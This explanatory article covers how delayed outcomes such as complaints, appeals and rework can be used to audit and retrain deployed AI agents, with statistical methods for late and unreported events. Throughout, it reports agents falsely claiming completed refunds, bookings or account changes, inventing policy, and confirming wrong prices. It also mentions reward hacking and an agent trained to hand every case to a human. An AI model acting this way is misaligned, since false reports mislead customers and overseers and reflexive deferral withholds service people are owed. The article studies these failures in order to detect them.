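# Delayed consequences as evidence about deployed AI agents

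## What is a delayed consequence, and how does it become evidence?

A delayed consequence, or late outcome, is a recorded event that follows a finished piece of work and helps show how well it went. Here the work is done by AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as issuing a refund, deciding an insurance request or changing a program's code. Each piece of work is called a case. Companies usually treat a case as closed when the agent finishes, but evidence about the quality of the work may arrive days or months later, when a customer comes back or a reviewer overturns the decision. A company can use that evidence to check or train the agent, but the events arrive slowly, people often fail to report them, and they can be hard to trace to anything the agent did.

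Suppose a customer returns an $80 coat to an online shop and asks the shop's support agent for a refund. The agent replies that the refund is on its way. The customer, pleased with the quick answer, rates the conversation five stars, and the case closes. But the agent never called the refund tool, the software function that moves the money, and the shop's billing system still lists the order as paid in full. Three weeks later the customer sees no refund on their card statement and complains.

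Agents sometimes claim to have completed actions that never happened. Banerjee, in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an article on Salesforce's engineering blog, points out that two runs of the same agent can end with the same sentence about a processed refund even though only one of them called the tool. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often this happens in tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers and a program then checks the database. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 616 of those failures, about 6% of all runs, the agent's last message claimed it had completed an action that had not taken place. Such claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system.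 Because these results come from simulations, they are a poor guide to how often any particular deployed agent makes such false claims.

### Kinds of late outcome

Most late outcomes are repeat contacts, complaints, reversals or rework, and one event can count as two of these.

A repeat contact, or callback, occurs when a customer comes back about the same problem after the case has closed. Alibaba counts repeat contacts on its Taobao marketplace for three days after a case closes, a period called the observation window. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI in Action* that 38% of after-sales chats in their data led to a repeat contact. Human workers handled those chats, sometimes with AI suggestions. The coat customer's message is both a complaint and a repeat contact, but at three weeks it would fall outside Alibaba's window.

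In a complaint, the customer also alleges that the company did something wrong. CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was flying because of a bereavement, that he could buy full-price tickets and claim a refund afterwards. He paid more than $1,600 instead of a bereavement fare of about $760, and won compensation from the airline in a 2024 small-claims ruling.

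A reversal is a later decision that undoes the first one, for example on appeal. US health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning approval before treatment, and patients or their doctors can appeal a denial. KFF, a health policy research organization, reports in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage (private plans within the federal program for older Americans), 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. KFF cautions against reading these as error rates. The insurer may have been wrong to deny the request, or the first request may have lacked the required documents, in which case an agent that denied it may have followed its rules correctly.

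Rework is the effort of correcting or redoing work that people had treated as finished. Software teams leave dated records of it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. The firm's developers added a background program to repair stuck interview sessions on June 16, 2026, and removed it on June 23. The code's history records the dates but not the reason, so Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether poor evaluation scores or the developers' own testing led to the removal.

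### Auditing an agent and rewarding it

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing what a system did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility, all from trustworthy evidence. An auditor of the refund agent would start from the complaint, search the log, find no call to the refund tool and report a failure. Rewarding the agent means using the same complaint to train it, as a score or a corrected example, so that the next version behaves differently.

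A measure has to meet a higher standard when it is used to train an agent than when it is used to audit one. An auditor can leave a case open, and Nian and colleagues include a verdict of "undecidable" for cases where the log lacks a field that the rule depends on. A training process has to turn each case into a signal or drop it, and if it drops the unclear ones, the agent learns only from cases that were easy to judge. Errors also spread further in training, because a misread complaint in an audit produces one wrong finding, which someone can appeal, while a consistent error in a reward changes how the agent treats every later customer. The agent may also learn to raise the score without doing better work (reward hacking).

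Training also requires locating the mistake. The complaint about the coat applies to the whole conversation and doesn't show whether the fault was the missing tool call or the polite greeting. This is the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which of a learning agent's earlier actions deserve reward or blame for a later result.

A system at Keeta, a food-delivery company owned by Meituan, shows how much work this takes. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) describes a customer service agent that Keeta retrains on the agent's failures in live use. An outside AI model inspects conversations continuously, and a failure counts only after independent review. The system then separates the agent's errors from faults in its tools or instructions, which go to the people responsible for those parts. When the agent was at fault, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision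 and attaches a verified correction. It judges each case by the policy in force at the time, since a refund rule may change before training begins. Keeta tests new versions of the agent on separate cases.

Over five rounds, the rate of bad cases found on inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model Keeta wanted to replace. The results depended heavily on the training method. When Jiang and colleagues tried preference optimization, a common technique for training a model to favor better answers over worse ones, the agent learned to hand customers to a human immediately and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. Keeta's signal comes from inspecting conversations, though, so the results don't show how well the approach would work on complaints that arrive weeks later.

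### From the action to the record

A mistake becomes evidence about an agent only after several steps, and some evidence is lost at each one. The agent acts, harm occurs, someone notices it and someone reports it. The company then has to link the report to the case, and the case to the version of the agent that handled it.

The loss can begin with the log of the action. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data, so an auditor knows the agent did something but cannot reconstruct what. In the refund case, the evidence is a missing tool call, which proves nothing unless the log is otherwise complete. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes logs at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank that hold the inputs, outputs and errors of every tool call.

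Many mistakes do no harm, or harm someone who can't complain. If the agent had refunded the coat twice, the shop would have lost $80 and the customer would have had little reason to tell the shop.

Harm also goes unnoticed, sometimes because of the agent's own messages. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that never verified a flight booking, yet entered two flights in the user's calendar as "confirmed" and reported that the booking was complete. A traveler with those entries might discover the problem only at the airport. An agent can also mislead someone who already suspects a problem. CX Foundation (2026) reports that a customer of the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap received an email saying that a price would more than double, although the company had told most customers to expect a rise of a few dollars. When the customer questioned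 the increase, an AI agent confirmed the false price.

Customers also take time to notice a problem. A case without a complaint may have gone well, or the customer may not have looked at the card statement yet. Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that nobody has seen the outcome by the time of the analysis, but it may still occur. They have methods for counting these cases properly. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports about five weeks of monitoring after a support agent launched, with no operational incidents on record. If that agent's customers took three weeks to complain, as the coat customer did, cases from the last three of those five weeks could not yet have produced a complaint.

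People often don't contest a decision that they know went against them. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports 4.1 million denials. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of them, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded. Roughly 380,000 denials were therefore reversed, while about 3.6 million were never appealed. The success rate may not apply to the unappealed denials, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Such data have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are visible only for some cases because of an earlier decision or someone's choice to report. It is hard to determine what can be inferred about the unreported cases.

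Willingness to report can also change over time. At micro1, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which suggests that the interview agent was improving. But between April and August, the share of applicants who came through referrals dropped from 79% to 44%, and later applicants may have been more or less willing to complain. Zhang and Esposito therefore treat the tickets as evidence only of the direction and rough size of the change.

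Next, someone has to match the report to a case. At micro1 this was impossible for single interviews, because the recordings that reviewers had scored had no identifier for the candidate or the job. Zhang and Esposito could only compare the trend in tickets with the trend in scores. Even when a report can be matched to a case, the case file may be wrong. *EAIR* (2026) describes a test in which an agent with no tool for changing accounts closed a ticket with a note that it had granted the customer priority support and a $49.99 rate lock. A later ticket cited these as "confirmed still active", although the account lookup just before it had come back empty. An investigator who relied on the notes would have concluded that the agent had granted both.

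Several people and systems may also have handled the case. Attribution means estimating how much each contributed to the outcome. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses another company's software to fetch sensitive data. If the log covers only the last call, the second agent appears to have acted alone.

The last link is to a version of the agent. By the time the coat customer complains, the shop may have switched to a new model or rewritten the agent's instructions. Nubank gives each component of its agents a separate version number, which helps, but a name or number does not always identify what was running. micro1 used fixed model names, but the supplier could still change the model behind a name. The largest single jump in the interview agent's quality scores came between May 21 and June 1, seven weeks after the previous release. Zhang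 and Esposito found no release to explain it. The cause could have been an unlogged change, a different mix of candidates, or the April release taking effect slowly.

### Quicker checks

The shop could have caught the missing refund three weeks earlier by checking the billing system when the case closed. The kinds of evidence available in this case compare as follows.

| Evidence | When it arrives | What it covers | Result for the coat refund |
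|---|---|---|---|
| User rating | Right after the conversation | The customer's impression | Five stars |
| Transcript review | Within hours or days | The messages, and the tool calls if the reviewer has them | Probably a pass, unless the reviewer looks for the tool call |
| Check of system records | Immediately | Whether the expected change took place | Failure found |
| Late outcome | After three weeks | Harm that someone noticed and reported | Failure found, if the company can trace the complaint |

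Customer ratings arrive quickly but provide limited evidence. Customers rated only about 15% of the Alibaba chats, and a rating mostly reflects how the conversation felt. In a randomized experiment with 5,940 of Alibaba's human workers, Ni and colleagues found that access to an AI assistant raised the average rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale but had no significant effect on repeat contacts. Ratings can also rise while the agent stays the same. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can send hard cases and frustrated customers straight to humans and leave the agent the easy ones. This changes the agent's case mix, or the difficulty and type of cases it receives.

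How much a transcript review picks up depends on what the reviewer is looking for. A contact-center rubric in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes an item that the worker passes if the customer shows no sign of dissatisfaction at the end of the call. The coat conversation would pass that item. AI reviewers did badly on this kind of failure when Advani asked five models to tell false claims of success from real successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for human review, the best AI reviewer caught 13% of the false successes. A simple classifier based on word counts caught 72%, though half of its flags were false alarms.

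The AI judge in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks* did better than Advani's reviewers and could generally spot false claims of completion from the agent's tool calls. Access to tool data cannot fully explain the difference, because Advani's reviewers also had the tool outputs. Those reviewers were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

Checks of system records avoid the problem of persuasive language. Salesforce's benchmark for business agents, as Banerjee describes it, passes a task only if the agent made the required changes in the right order and altered nothing else. Such a check can still miss failures if its list of requirements is incomplete. For *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), human auditors judged 16 runs without knowing the checking program's verdicts. They rejected two runs that the program had accepted, both because of requirements it did not cover. The researchers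 had chosen the 16 runs to probe specific weaknesses, so the result does not give a general error rate.

Some failures leave no error in the system's records. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, so the booking system should have shown full-price tickets, and the chatbot had no refund to issue that day. A reviewer could have caught the false promise by comparing the conversation with the airline's fare rules. Otherwise, the mistake would surface only when Moffatt asked for the refund.

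## How should cases be counted when the outcome may still arrive?

A new version of an agent tends to look better than the version it replaces because its failures have had less time to surface. Customers of the old version have had months to open a card statement, notice a missing refund and complain, while customers of the new one may have had two weeks. Comparing complaints per closed case therefore uses a nearly complete count for the old version and a partial one for the new.

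Suppose the shop's old refund agent drew 30 complaints per 1,000 cases within twelve weeks of the cases closing, by which time nearly all complaints have arrived. In the shop's past records, half of all complaints arrived in the first two weeks. The new agent has drawn 18 per 1,000 after two weeks. If its complaints follow the same schedule, it will end up with about 36 per 1,000, which is 20% more than the old agent, although comparing 18 with 30 directly would make it look 40% better.

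### Scaling up a partial count

Actuaries call this calculation the chain-ladder method and use it to estimate what an insurer will owe for accidents that policyholders have not yet reported. An actuary groups past claims by the date of the accident, works out how much each group's total grew from one age to the next, and multiplies a young group's total by the growth still to come. If the old agent's complaints stood at 15 per 1,000 after two weeks, 25 after six and 30 after twelve, the growth factors are 25/15 ≈ 1.67 and 30/25 = 1.2. Together they make a factor of 2, so a rate of 18 per 1,000 at two weeks gives an estimate of 18 × 2 = 36 per 1,000 at twelve.

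The method requires knowing how old each case is. Two weeks after a launch, only the first day's cases are two weeks old, and yesterday's have had almost no time to draw complaints. The shop therefore has to group cases by closing date and give each group its own factor. The youngest groups need the largest factors, which also magnify random variation. If 5% of a group's complaints have arrived, one extra complaint adds 20 to the estimate.

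The chain-ladder also assumes that complaints about the new agent arrive with the same delays as past complaints. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives an equation for this problem in online advertising, where the event is a purchase after a click. The rate seen in a short window equals the eventual rate multiplied by the share of events that arrive within that window. A low rate could therefore mean that few events will occur or that they are arriving slowly, and data from that window alone cannot show which.

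A new agent can easily change how soon complaints arrive. If it ends each conversation with a link for reporting problems, customers may complain sooner. If 75% of complaints then arrive within two weeks, the 18 complaints imply a final total of only 24, and the new agent is better than the old one. If the agent instead tells customers that refunds take up to three weeks, they will wait before complaining. If only 30% of complaints then arrive within two weeks, the same 18 imply a total of 60. The two agents are tied if the share is 60%. The shop can find out the actual share only by following some of the new agent's cases for longer.

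Growth in the number of cases distorts the schedule too. Suppose 2% of cases lead to a complaint, half of them in the week the case closes and half in the week after. A shop that closed 1,000 cases last week and 2,000 this week then receives 10 complaints this week about last week's cases and 20 about this week's. Two-thirds of these complaints arrived in the week the case closed, but the true share is half. During a rapid rollout, a shop that estimates the schedule from incoming complaints will therefore scale up its recent counts too little. Li, Sha and colleagues correct for this by weighting each possible delay by the number of purchases they expect from clicks of that age. Removing the correction made their predictions worse on both of their datasets.

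### Combining cases of different ages

The Kaplan-Meier curve, a standard tool in medical statistics, uses every case for as long as it was followed. The analyst divides the time after closing into short steps. For each step, the analyst takes the cases followed through that step with no earlier complaint and computes the share that drew a complaint during it, called the hazard. Multiplying together the shares that drew no complaint in each step up to a given age gives the proportion of cases still free of complaints at that age. The same method can show how long an agent's code lasts before someone rewrites it.

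Suppose 1,000 cases closed two weeks ago and another 1,000 closed one week ago. In their first week, 20 of the older cases and 16 of the newer ones received a complaint, or 1.8% of all 2,000. Only the older cases have had a second week, in which 10 of the 980 still without a complaint received one, or 1.02%. The share free of complaints after two weeks is therefore 0.982 × 0.9898 = 0.972, so about 2.8% of cases receive a complaint by then. A raw count of 46 in 2,000 gives 2.3%, which is too low because the newer cases have not had their second week. Counting only the older cases gives 3.0%, but leaves out the first-week data from the newer ones.

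This assumes that the newer cases will develop in their second week as the older ones did. If the agent or the mix of cases changes between the two weeks, the assumption fails, so each version of the agent needs its own curve.

*MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to advertising, using a machine learning model that predicts a separate hazard for each stretch of time after a click. The model can learn from the first stretch as soon as it ends, without waiting for the whole period. However, its rule for recent clicks pushes the estimated hazard up, because a click in an unfinished stretch counts if a purchase has already happened, while a click of the same age with no purchase does not. An auditor can avoid this bias by using only age to choose which cases to count.

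Analysts often compare two groups by their hazard ratio, here the new agent's hazard divided by the old agent's at the same age. In the refund example, the new agent has 18 complaints per 1,000 after two weeks and the old one had 15 at that age, so the ratio is about 1.2. This comparison doesn't require scaling up the early counts, but a single ratio describes the two agents well only if it stays roughly constant as cases age.

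The ratio of the new agent's complaints to the old agent's would change over time if the new agent's customers complained sooner. If 75% of the new agent's complaints arrived in the first two weeks, the ratio would be about 1.2 for that period. After that, the new agent would draw 6 more complaints per 1,000 and the old agent 15, a ratio of about 0.4. A shop that stopped counting at two weeks would reject the new agent, even though its final total would be 24 complaints per 1,000 against the old agent's 30. Plotting both curves, or reporting separate ratios for early and late periods, would show the change once the data exist.

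### Customers who leave before they complain

A customer who closes their account can no longer complain about the agent. Statisticians call the closure a competing event, meaning one that prevents the outcome of interest. It differs from censoring, where the outcome may still occur after the analyst stops looking.

Suppose 1,000 customers use the agent. In the first month 20 complain, and another 180 leave for good at the end of the month. In the second month 16 of the remaining 800 complain. If the analyst treats the leavers as censored, the hazard is 2% in each month and the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%. But only 36 of the 1,000 customers, or 3.6%, complained. The higher figure estimates what would have happened if nobody had left, and it holds only if the leavers would have complained at the same rate as the customers who stayed. People who leave because of a bad experience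 might well have complained more.

The 3.6% figure is the cumulative incidence. For each month, the analyst multiplies that month's hazard by the share of customers who have neither complained nor left, then adds the results: 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.036. This correctly describes what happened, but it can make an agent that drives customers away look better than it is, since every departure removes a possible complaint. Auditors should report departures alongside complaints.

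Other outcomes need two events in a row. An insurer can reverse a denial on appeal only after someone appeals, and each step has its own delay. In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a similar sequence in advertising data from Taobao, where a user clicks, buys and may later ask for a refund. They computed the chance of a lasting purchase as the chance of a purchase multiplied by the chance that it isn't refunded. Their predicted total was 4% too high when they predicted the two steps separately, compared with 24% too high when they predicted lasting purchases in a single step.

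The chance that a denial will be reversed on appeal is the chance that the patient appeals multiplied by the chance that the appeal succeeds. An auditor who counts every recent denial as correct unless it has been reversed overlooks appeals that patients have not yet filed or that the insurer has not yet decided.

### A probability for each silent case

A company that wants to train an agent, or to pick closed cases for a second look, needs to know how likely a silent case is to go wrong later. Olivier Chapelle proposed a way to calculate this in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). A purchase can come up to a month after someone clicks an advertisement. Counting every click that hasn't yet led to a purchase as a failure gives the model some false labels, but waiting a month to label each click means training it on old data.

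Applied to complaints, Chapelle's model assumes that a case will eventually draw a complaint with probability p. If it does, the delay follows an exponential distribution with rate r per day, so the average delay is 1/r days. The chance that the delay is longer than t days is then exp(−r t), and the probability density at d days is r exp(−r d).

A complaint that arrives after d days requires that the case was going to draw one and that the delay was d. Its contribution to the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model, is therefore

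p r exp(−r d).

A case that has been silent for e days can have come about in two ways. Either no complaint will ever come, with probability 1 − p, or one is coming but takes longer than e days, with probability p exp(−r e). The contribution is the sum:

1 − p + p exp(−r e).

The likelihood of the whole record is the product of the contributions of all cases, and fitting the model means finding the p and r that make it largest. Both p and r can depend on the details of the case, so a refund request can have different values from a change of address.

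The second formula also gives the chance that a silent case will still draw a complaint. It is the part of the sum that belongs to late complaints, divided by the whole:

p exp(−r e) / (1 − p + p exp(−r e)).

If p = 0.04 and the average delay is 20 days, then r = 0.05. After 10 days without a complaint, exp(−0.5) is 0.607, so the numerator is 0.0243 and the denominator is 0.9843. The chance that a complaint will still arrive has fallen from 4% to 2.5%. After 60 days, it is 0.2%. The lack of a complaint is therefore weak evidence of good work in a recent case, but much stronger evidence in an old one. The model does not include harm that customers never report.

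With an average delay of 20 days, half of all complaints arrive within two weeks, so the model gives the same answer as the chain-ladder in the refund example. It also has the same difficulty with very young cases. After two days, an agent with p = 4% and an average delay of 20 days would have about 3.8 complaints per 1,000 cases, and one with p = 8% and an average delay of 40 days would have about 3.9. The shop could hardly tell the two apart, although the second agent will end up with twice as many complaints.

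### Corrections since 2014

Real delays rarely follow an exponential curve. The exponential model gives an outstanding complaint the same chance of arriving on any day, but complaints about missing refunds, for example, might cluster around the arrival of card statements. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, replaced this constant chance, or hazard, with one built from many overlapping bumps along the time axis. The model fits the height of each bump to the data, so the delay curve can take almost any shape, and the shape can differ from case to case. It predicted purchases better than Chapelle's model on real advertising data. A company still can't check any curve against delays longer than its records cover.

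In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020) weight each case in training instead of choosing a delay curve. Suppose 4% of cases eventually draw a complaint, and 39% of those complaints arrive within ten days, as they do with an average delay of 20 days. Each complaint about a ten-day-old case then counts 1/0.39, or about 2.5, times to account for complaints still to come. Each silent case counts 0.975 times, the chance that it stays silent. Out of 1,000 ten-day-old cases, about 16 have drawn a complaint so far. After weighting, the complaints count as 40 and the silent cases as 960, which restores the eventual rate of 4%.

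To estimate the weights, Yasui and colleagues pick a date in the past, pretend that the records stopped there, and check which of the purchases known today had arrived by then. The weights therefore depend on the timing of past outcomes, as chain-ladder estimates do.

A system that trains continuously may first treat a click as a failure, then train on it again as a success if a purchase follows. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction*, point out that earlier weighting schemes still trained on the first, false label as if it were true. Their method estimates the chance that a click with no purchase yet will still lead to one, and uses that estimate to count the click partly as a success and partly as a failure.

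*Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) corrects a trained model after some of its training labels turn out to be wrong. An influence function estimates how the model's parameters would differ if one training example had a different label. When a late purchase arrives, the method subtracts the effect of the old label and adds that of the new one, without retraining.

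They trained models on 14 days of clicks from the advertising company Criteo and tested them after a ten-day gap. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random click that led to a purchase above a random click that did not. With a simple neural network, the uncorrected model scored 0.8353 and full retraining on the updated labels scored 0.8419. The influence method scored 0.8411, and its update took 15 seconds, compared with more than 22 minutes to train the original model. Chapelle's model scored 0.8355, barely better than no correction, and with a 14-day gap it fell below the uncorrected model. The influence method had an advantage in this comparison because it used purchases recorded during the gap, while Chapelle's model had to predict them. The influence method does not account for complaints that have yet to arrive, so it can update an agent's training but cannot forecast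 a final complaint rate.

Some outcomes build up over time, such as the hours several people spend redoing the same piece of work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, studied the total value of purchases in the seven days after a click on Taobao. About 40% of the value came from immediate purchases, and a little over 60% had arrived after a day. A model trained on these partial totals as they came in ranked clicks better than one trained daily on complete totals (AUC 0.8165 against 0.8055), but slightly fewer of its predicted amounts were within 20% of the true value (25.0% against 25.6%). They then added a correction that predicts how much each total will still grow, a further round of training on the complete totals, and separate treatment of repeat buyers. The combined system beat both models on both measures,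 with an AUC of 0.8235 and 26.1% of predicted amounts within 20% of the true value.

Li, Sha and colleagues at Kuaishou, the company behind the video app Kwai, ran the broadest comparison, testing methods on Criteo's public data and on 174 million clicks of their own. Each method updated its model every hour using labels taken one hour after the click, and they scored its predictions against purchases over 30 days. For each method, the percentages below show how much it closed the gap in AUC between a model that treated the one-hour labels as final and one given the 30-day outcomes in advance, which is impossible in practice.

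| Method | Treatment of late events | Criteo | Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapelle's model | Estimates an eventual probability and a delay | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Yasui and colleagues | Weights each label by how complete it is | 33.9% | 25.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Splits silent cases into likely successes and failures | 47.6% | 19.3% |
| Ding and colleagues | Adjusts the trained model when a late event arrives | 55.8% | 50.7% |
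| Li, Sha and colleagues | Learns delays from late events, corrected for changing volume | 81.8% | 72.7% |

Scores on the Criteo data ranged only from 0.8353 to 0.8426, and the winning method was from the same people who ran the comparison. The older methods may also rank differently on other data. In tests by Tejera Vicente and colleagues, their own newer method only matched the 2020 weighting method.

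AUC is also a poor measure for an audit because it depends only on the order of the predictions. A model that halves every complaint rate scores the same as one that gets the rates right. Auditors need to compare the predicted number of events with the actual number. In a live test on Kwai, the method from *TWICE* raised the ratio of predicted to actual purchases from 0.961 to 0.990. Revenue rose by 1.9% and purchases by 2.1% compared with the previous system, which used weights similar to those of Yasui and colleagues.

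### How long to wait

A short observation window gives an early answer but misses harm that appears later. If complaints take 20 days on average to arrive and the delays are exponentially distributed, a three-day window catches 14% of them and a 30-day window catches 78%. Catching 90% takes 46 days. A company that replaces its agent every month would by then be judging a version it no longer uses. A longer window also includes more events unrelated to the agent.

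The right waiting period depends on how quickly the outcome arrives. Chen and colleagues found that 61% of purchases on Taobao came within half an hour of the click and 91% within a week, compared with 42% and 81% in Criteo's data. Yasui and colleagues, using Criteo's public data, put the share within the first hour at only 30%. This disagreement is a good reason for a company to measure how quickly outcomes arrive in its own cases and to state how it counted them.

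A company can keep the observation window long and still take a first reading early. Luo and colleagues varied how soon after a click they first checked for a purchase, from about four minutes to six hours. Predictions were best at about 72 minutes and got worse after that, because the gain in correct labels no longer made up for the older data. Even a simple model that trained on incomplete labels beat one that trained once a day on complete labels, with an AUC of 0.7525 against 0.7476. Shopping habits change by the hour, but insurance appeals probably change more slowly, so a longer wait would do less harm there.

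With a good estimate of the delays, the timing of the first reading matters less. When Li, Sha and colleagues moved that reading from one hour to 24 hours, their method closed between 89.6% and 91.0% of the gap in log loss, a measure of how accurate the predicted probabilities are.

Early readings are riskier when a company uses them to monitor an agent. Suppose a dashboard covers cases from the past seven days and fills in missing outcomes with a model's predictions, while complaints take three weeks to arrive. Nearly every case then drops off the dashboard before its real outcome is known. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that such a display consists only of the model's predictions, and that corrections help only if outcomes arrive quickly compared with the period displayed. The company could use a different early signal, such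 as a check of the billing system, but it would first have to establish that the signal predicts complaints.

A final verdict may require waiting. Li, Sha and colleagues ran their live test on Kwai for eight days and calculated the results only after 30 days had passed since the last click.

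## What can be inferred when many bad outcomes are never reported?

Waiting helps only with complaints that someone will eventually make. In the refund example, a case with no complaint after 60 days has only a 0.2% chance of still drawing one, but far more than 0.2% of such cases may have gone badly. Suppose that 4% of customers complain, always with good reason, and that only one in four harmed customers ever complains. The agent then harmed 16% of its customers, and the 12% who were harmed but stayed silent make up one in eight of all customers who never complain.

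An analyst has to decide when to stop treating an outcome as late and count it as missing. Appeals usually have a deadline, after which a denial can no longer be appealed. Complaints often have none, so the analyst has to use past delays to judge when nearly all of them have arrived.

### What appeals can show

Suppose an insurer's agent denies 1,000 claims, patients appeal 100 of the denials, and the insurer overturns 80. Assume for now that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. The agent was then wrong in 80% of the appealed cases. Its error rate across all 1,000 denials could be anywhere from 8% (80 in 1,000), if the other 900 were all correct, to 98% (980 in 1,000), if they were all wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow these bounds.

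Extra assumptions can narrow the range of possible error rates. Suppose patients appeal 100 of an insurer's 1,000 denials and win 80. If patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, at most 80% of the unappealed denials are wrong, which lowers the upper bound on the overall error rate from 98% to 80%. The analyst could also assume that appealed and unappealed denials of the same type are equally likely to be wrong. If 400 of the denials were for scans, with 72 of 80 appeals successful, and 600 were for equipment, with 8 of 20 successful, applying the 90% and 40% success rates to all denials of each type gives an overall error rate of 60%. This estimate is still too high if patients decide whether to appeal based partly on strengths of their case that the insurer's records don't show.

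Reviewing a random sample of the unappealed denials replaces guesswork with an estimate. If reviewers check 200 of the 900 and find 30 wrong, the estimated error rate for all 900 is 15%, or about 135 denials. Adding the 80 reversals gives 215 wrong denials in 1,000, or 21.5%. With a sample of 200, the true figure could be anywhere from about 17% to 26%, a far narrower range than the appeals gave.

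The table applies the same calculation to Medicare Advantage. The first row uses KFF's figures for 2024. The other rows cover care after a hospital stay and come from government reports that KFF summarizes in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The bounds still assume that a reversal means an error.

| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
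|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

These data cannot show whether denials of skilled nursing care or denials of long-term hospital care were wrong more often. Skilled nursing denials look far worse when judged by successful appeals, but the bounds on how often each type was wrong overlap almost completely.

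Nobody can repeat this calculation for 2025. The 67% success rate that KFF reported for that year covers only non-urgent requests, and insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received. An insurer that reports a success rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. A proposed federal rule would require insurers to publish the number of appeals.

### Why insurers reverse decisions

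Even when the first request was complete, an insurer may reverse a denial because a second reviewer applies a different standard or because fighting the appeal would cost more than paying. Medicare Advantage insurers have a particular reason to reverse denials, because any denial they uphold on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF points out that losing there hurts the plan's public star rating. Medicaid managed care and the federal insurance marketplace have no automatic outside review, which may help explain why insurers overturn fewer appealed denials there.

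If we don't assume that reversals correct errors, the bounds in the worked example widen to 0% and 100%. Reviewers therefore need to check appealed cases too. If they find that 60 of the 80 reversed denials were wrong, along with 5 of the 20 that the insurer upheld, the estimated total is 60 + 5 + 135 = 200 wrong denials, or 20%. This is close to the earlier estimate of 21.5% because most of the errors were among the denials that nobody appealed.

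An initial denial can be wrong even when the appeal that overturns it includes new evidence. In one case, an insurer denied a CT scan to a patient with endometrial cancer, then approved it five weeks after the first request, once the patient's provider had appealed and sent more information. Government physicians who read the file found that the original request already contained enough to justify the scan. Without that review, an auditor might have concluded that the insurer was right to refuse until the information arrived.

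### A random review of real denials

That case comes from *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services. The office randomly sampled treatment requests that 15 large insurers had denied in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts checked 247 denials against Medicare's coverage rules and passed those that raised medical questions to a physician. If the physician thought the treatment was necessary, or was unsure, a panel of three physicians decided.

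The office estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules. Denials of such requests that were reversed within three months made up only 3% of all denials, so another 10% were wrong by Medicare's rules and still in force. In the sample, insurers had reversed every wrongful denial that anyone appealed, so nobody had appealed the remaining ones.

According to KFF, patients and providers appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and won more than 80% of those appeals. From these figures alone, the error rate could have been anywhere from about 6% to almost 99%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. The review's 13% is near the bottom of that range. Evidently, either people who appealed had much stronger cases than people who did not, or insurers often overturned denials they could have upheld.

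There is some evidence that insurers approved requests on appeal that the reviewers would have denied. In 2018, insurers overturned about 86,000 of 1.5 million denials on appeal, or 5.7%. If they overturned a similar share in June 2019, nearly half of those reversals were for such requests. This evidence is weak because the two figures cover different periods and groups of insurers.

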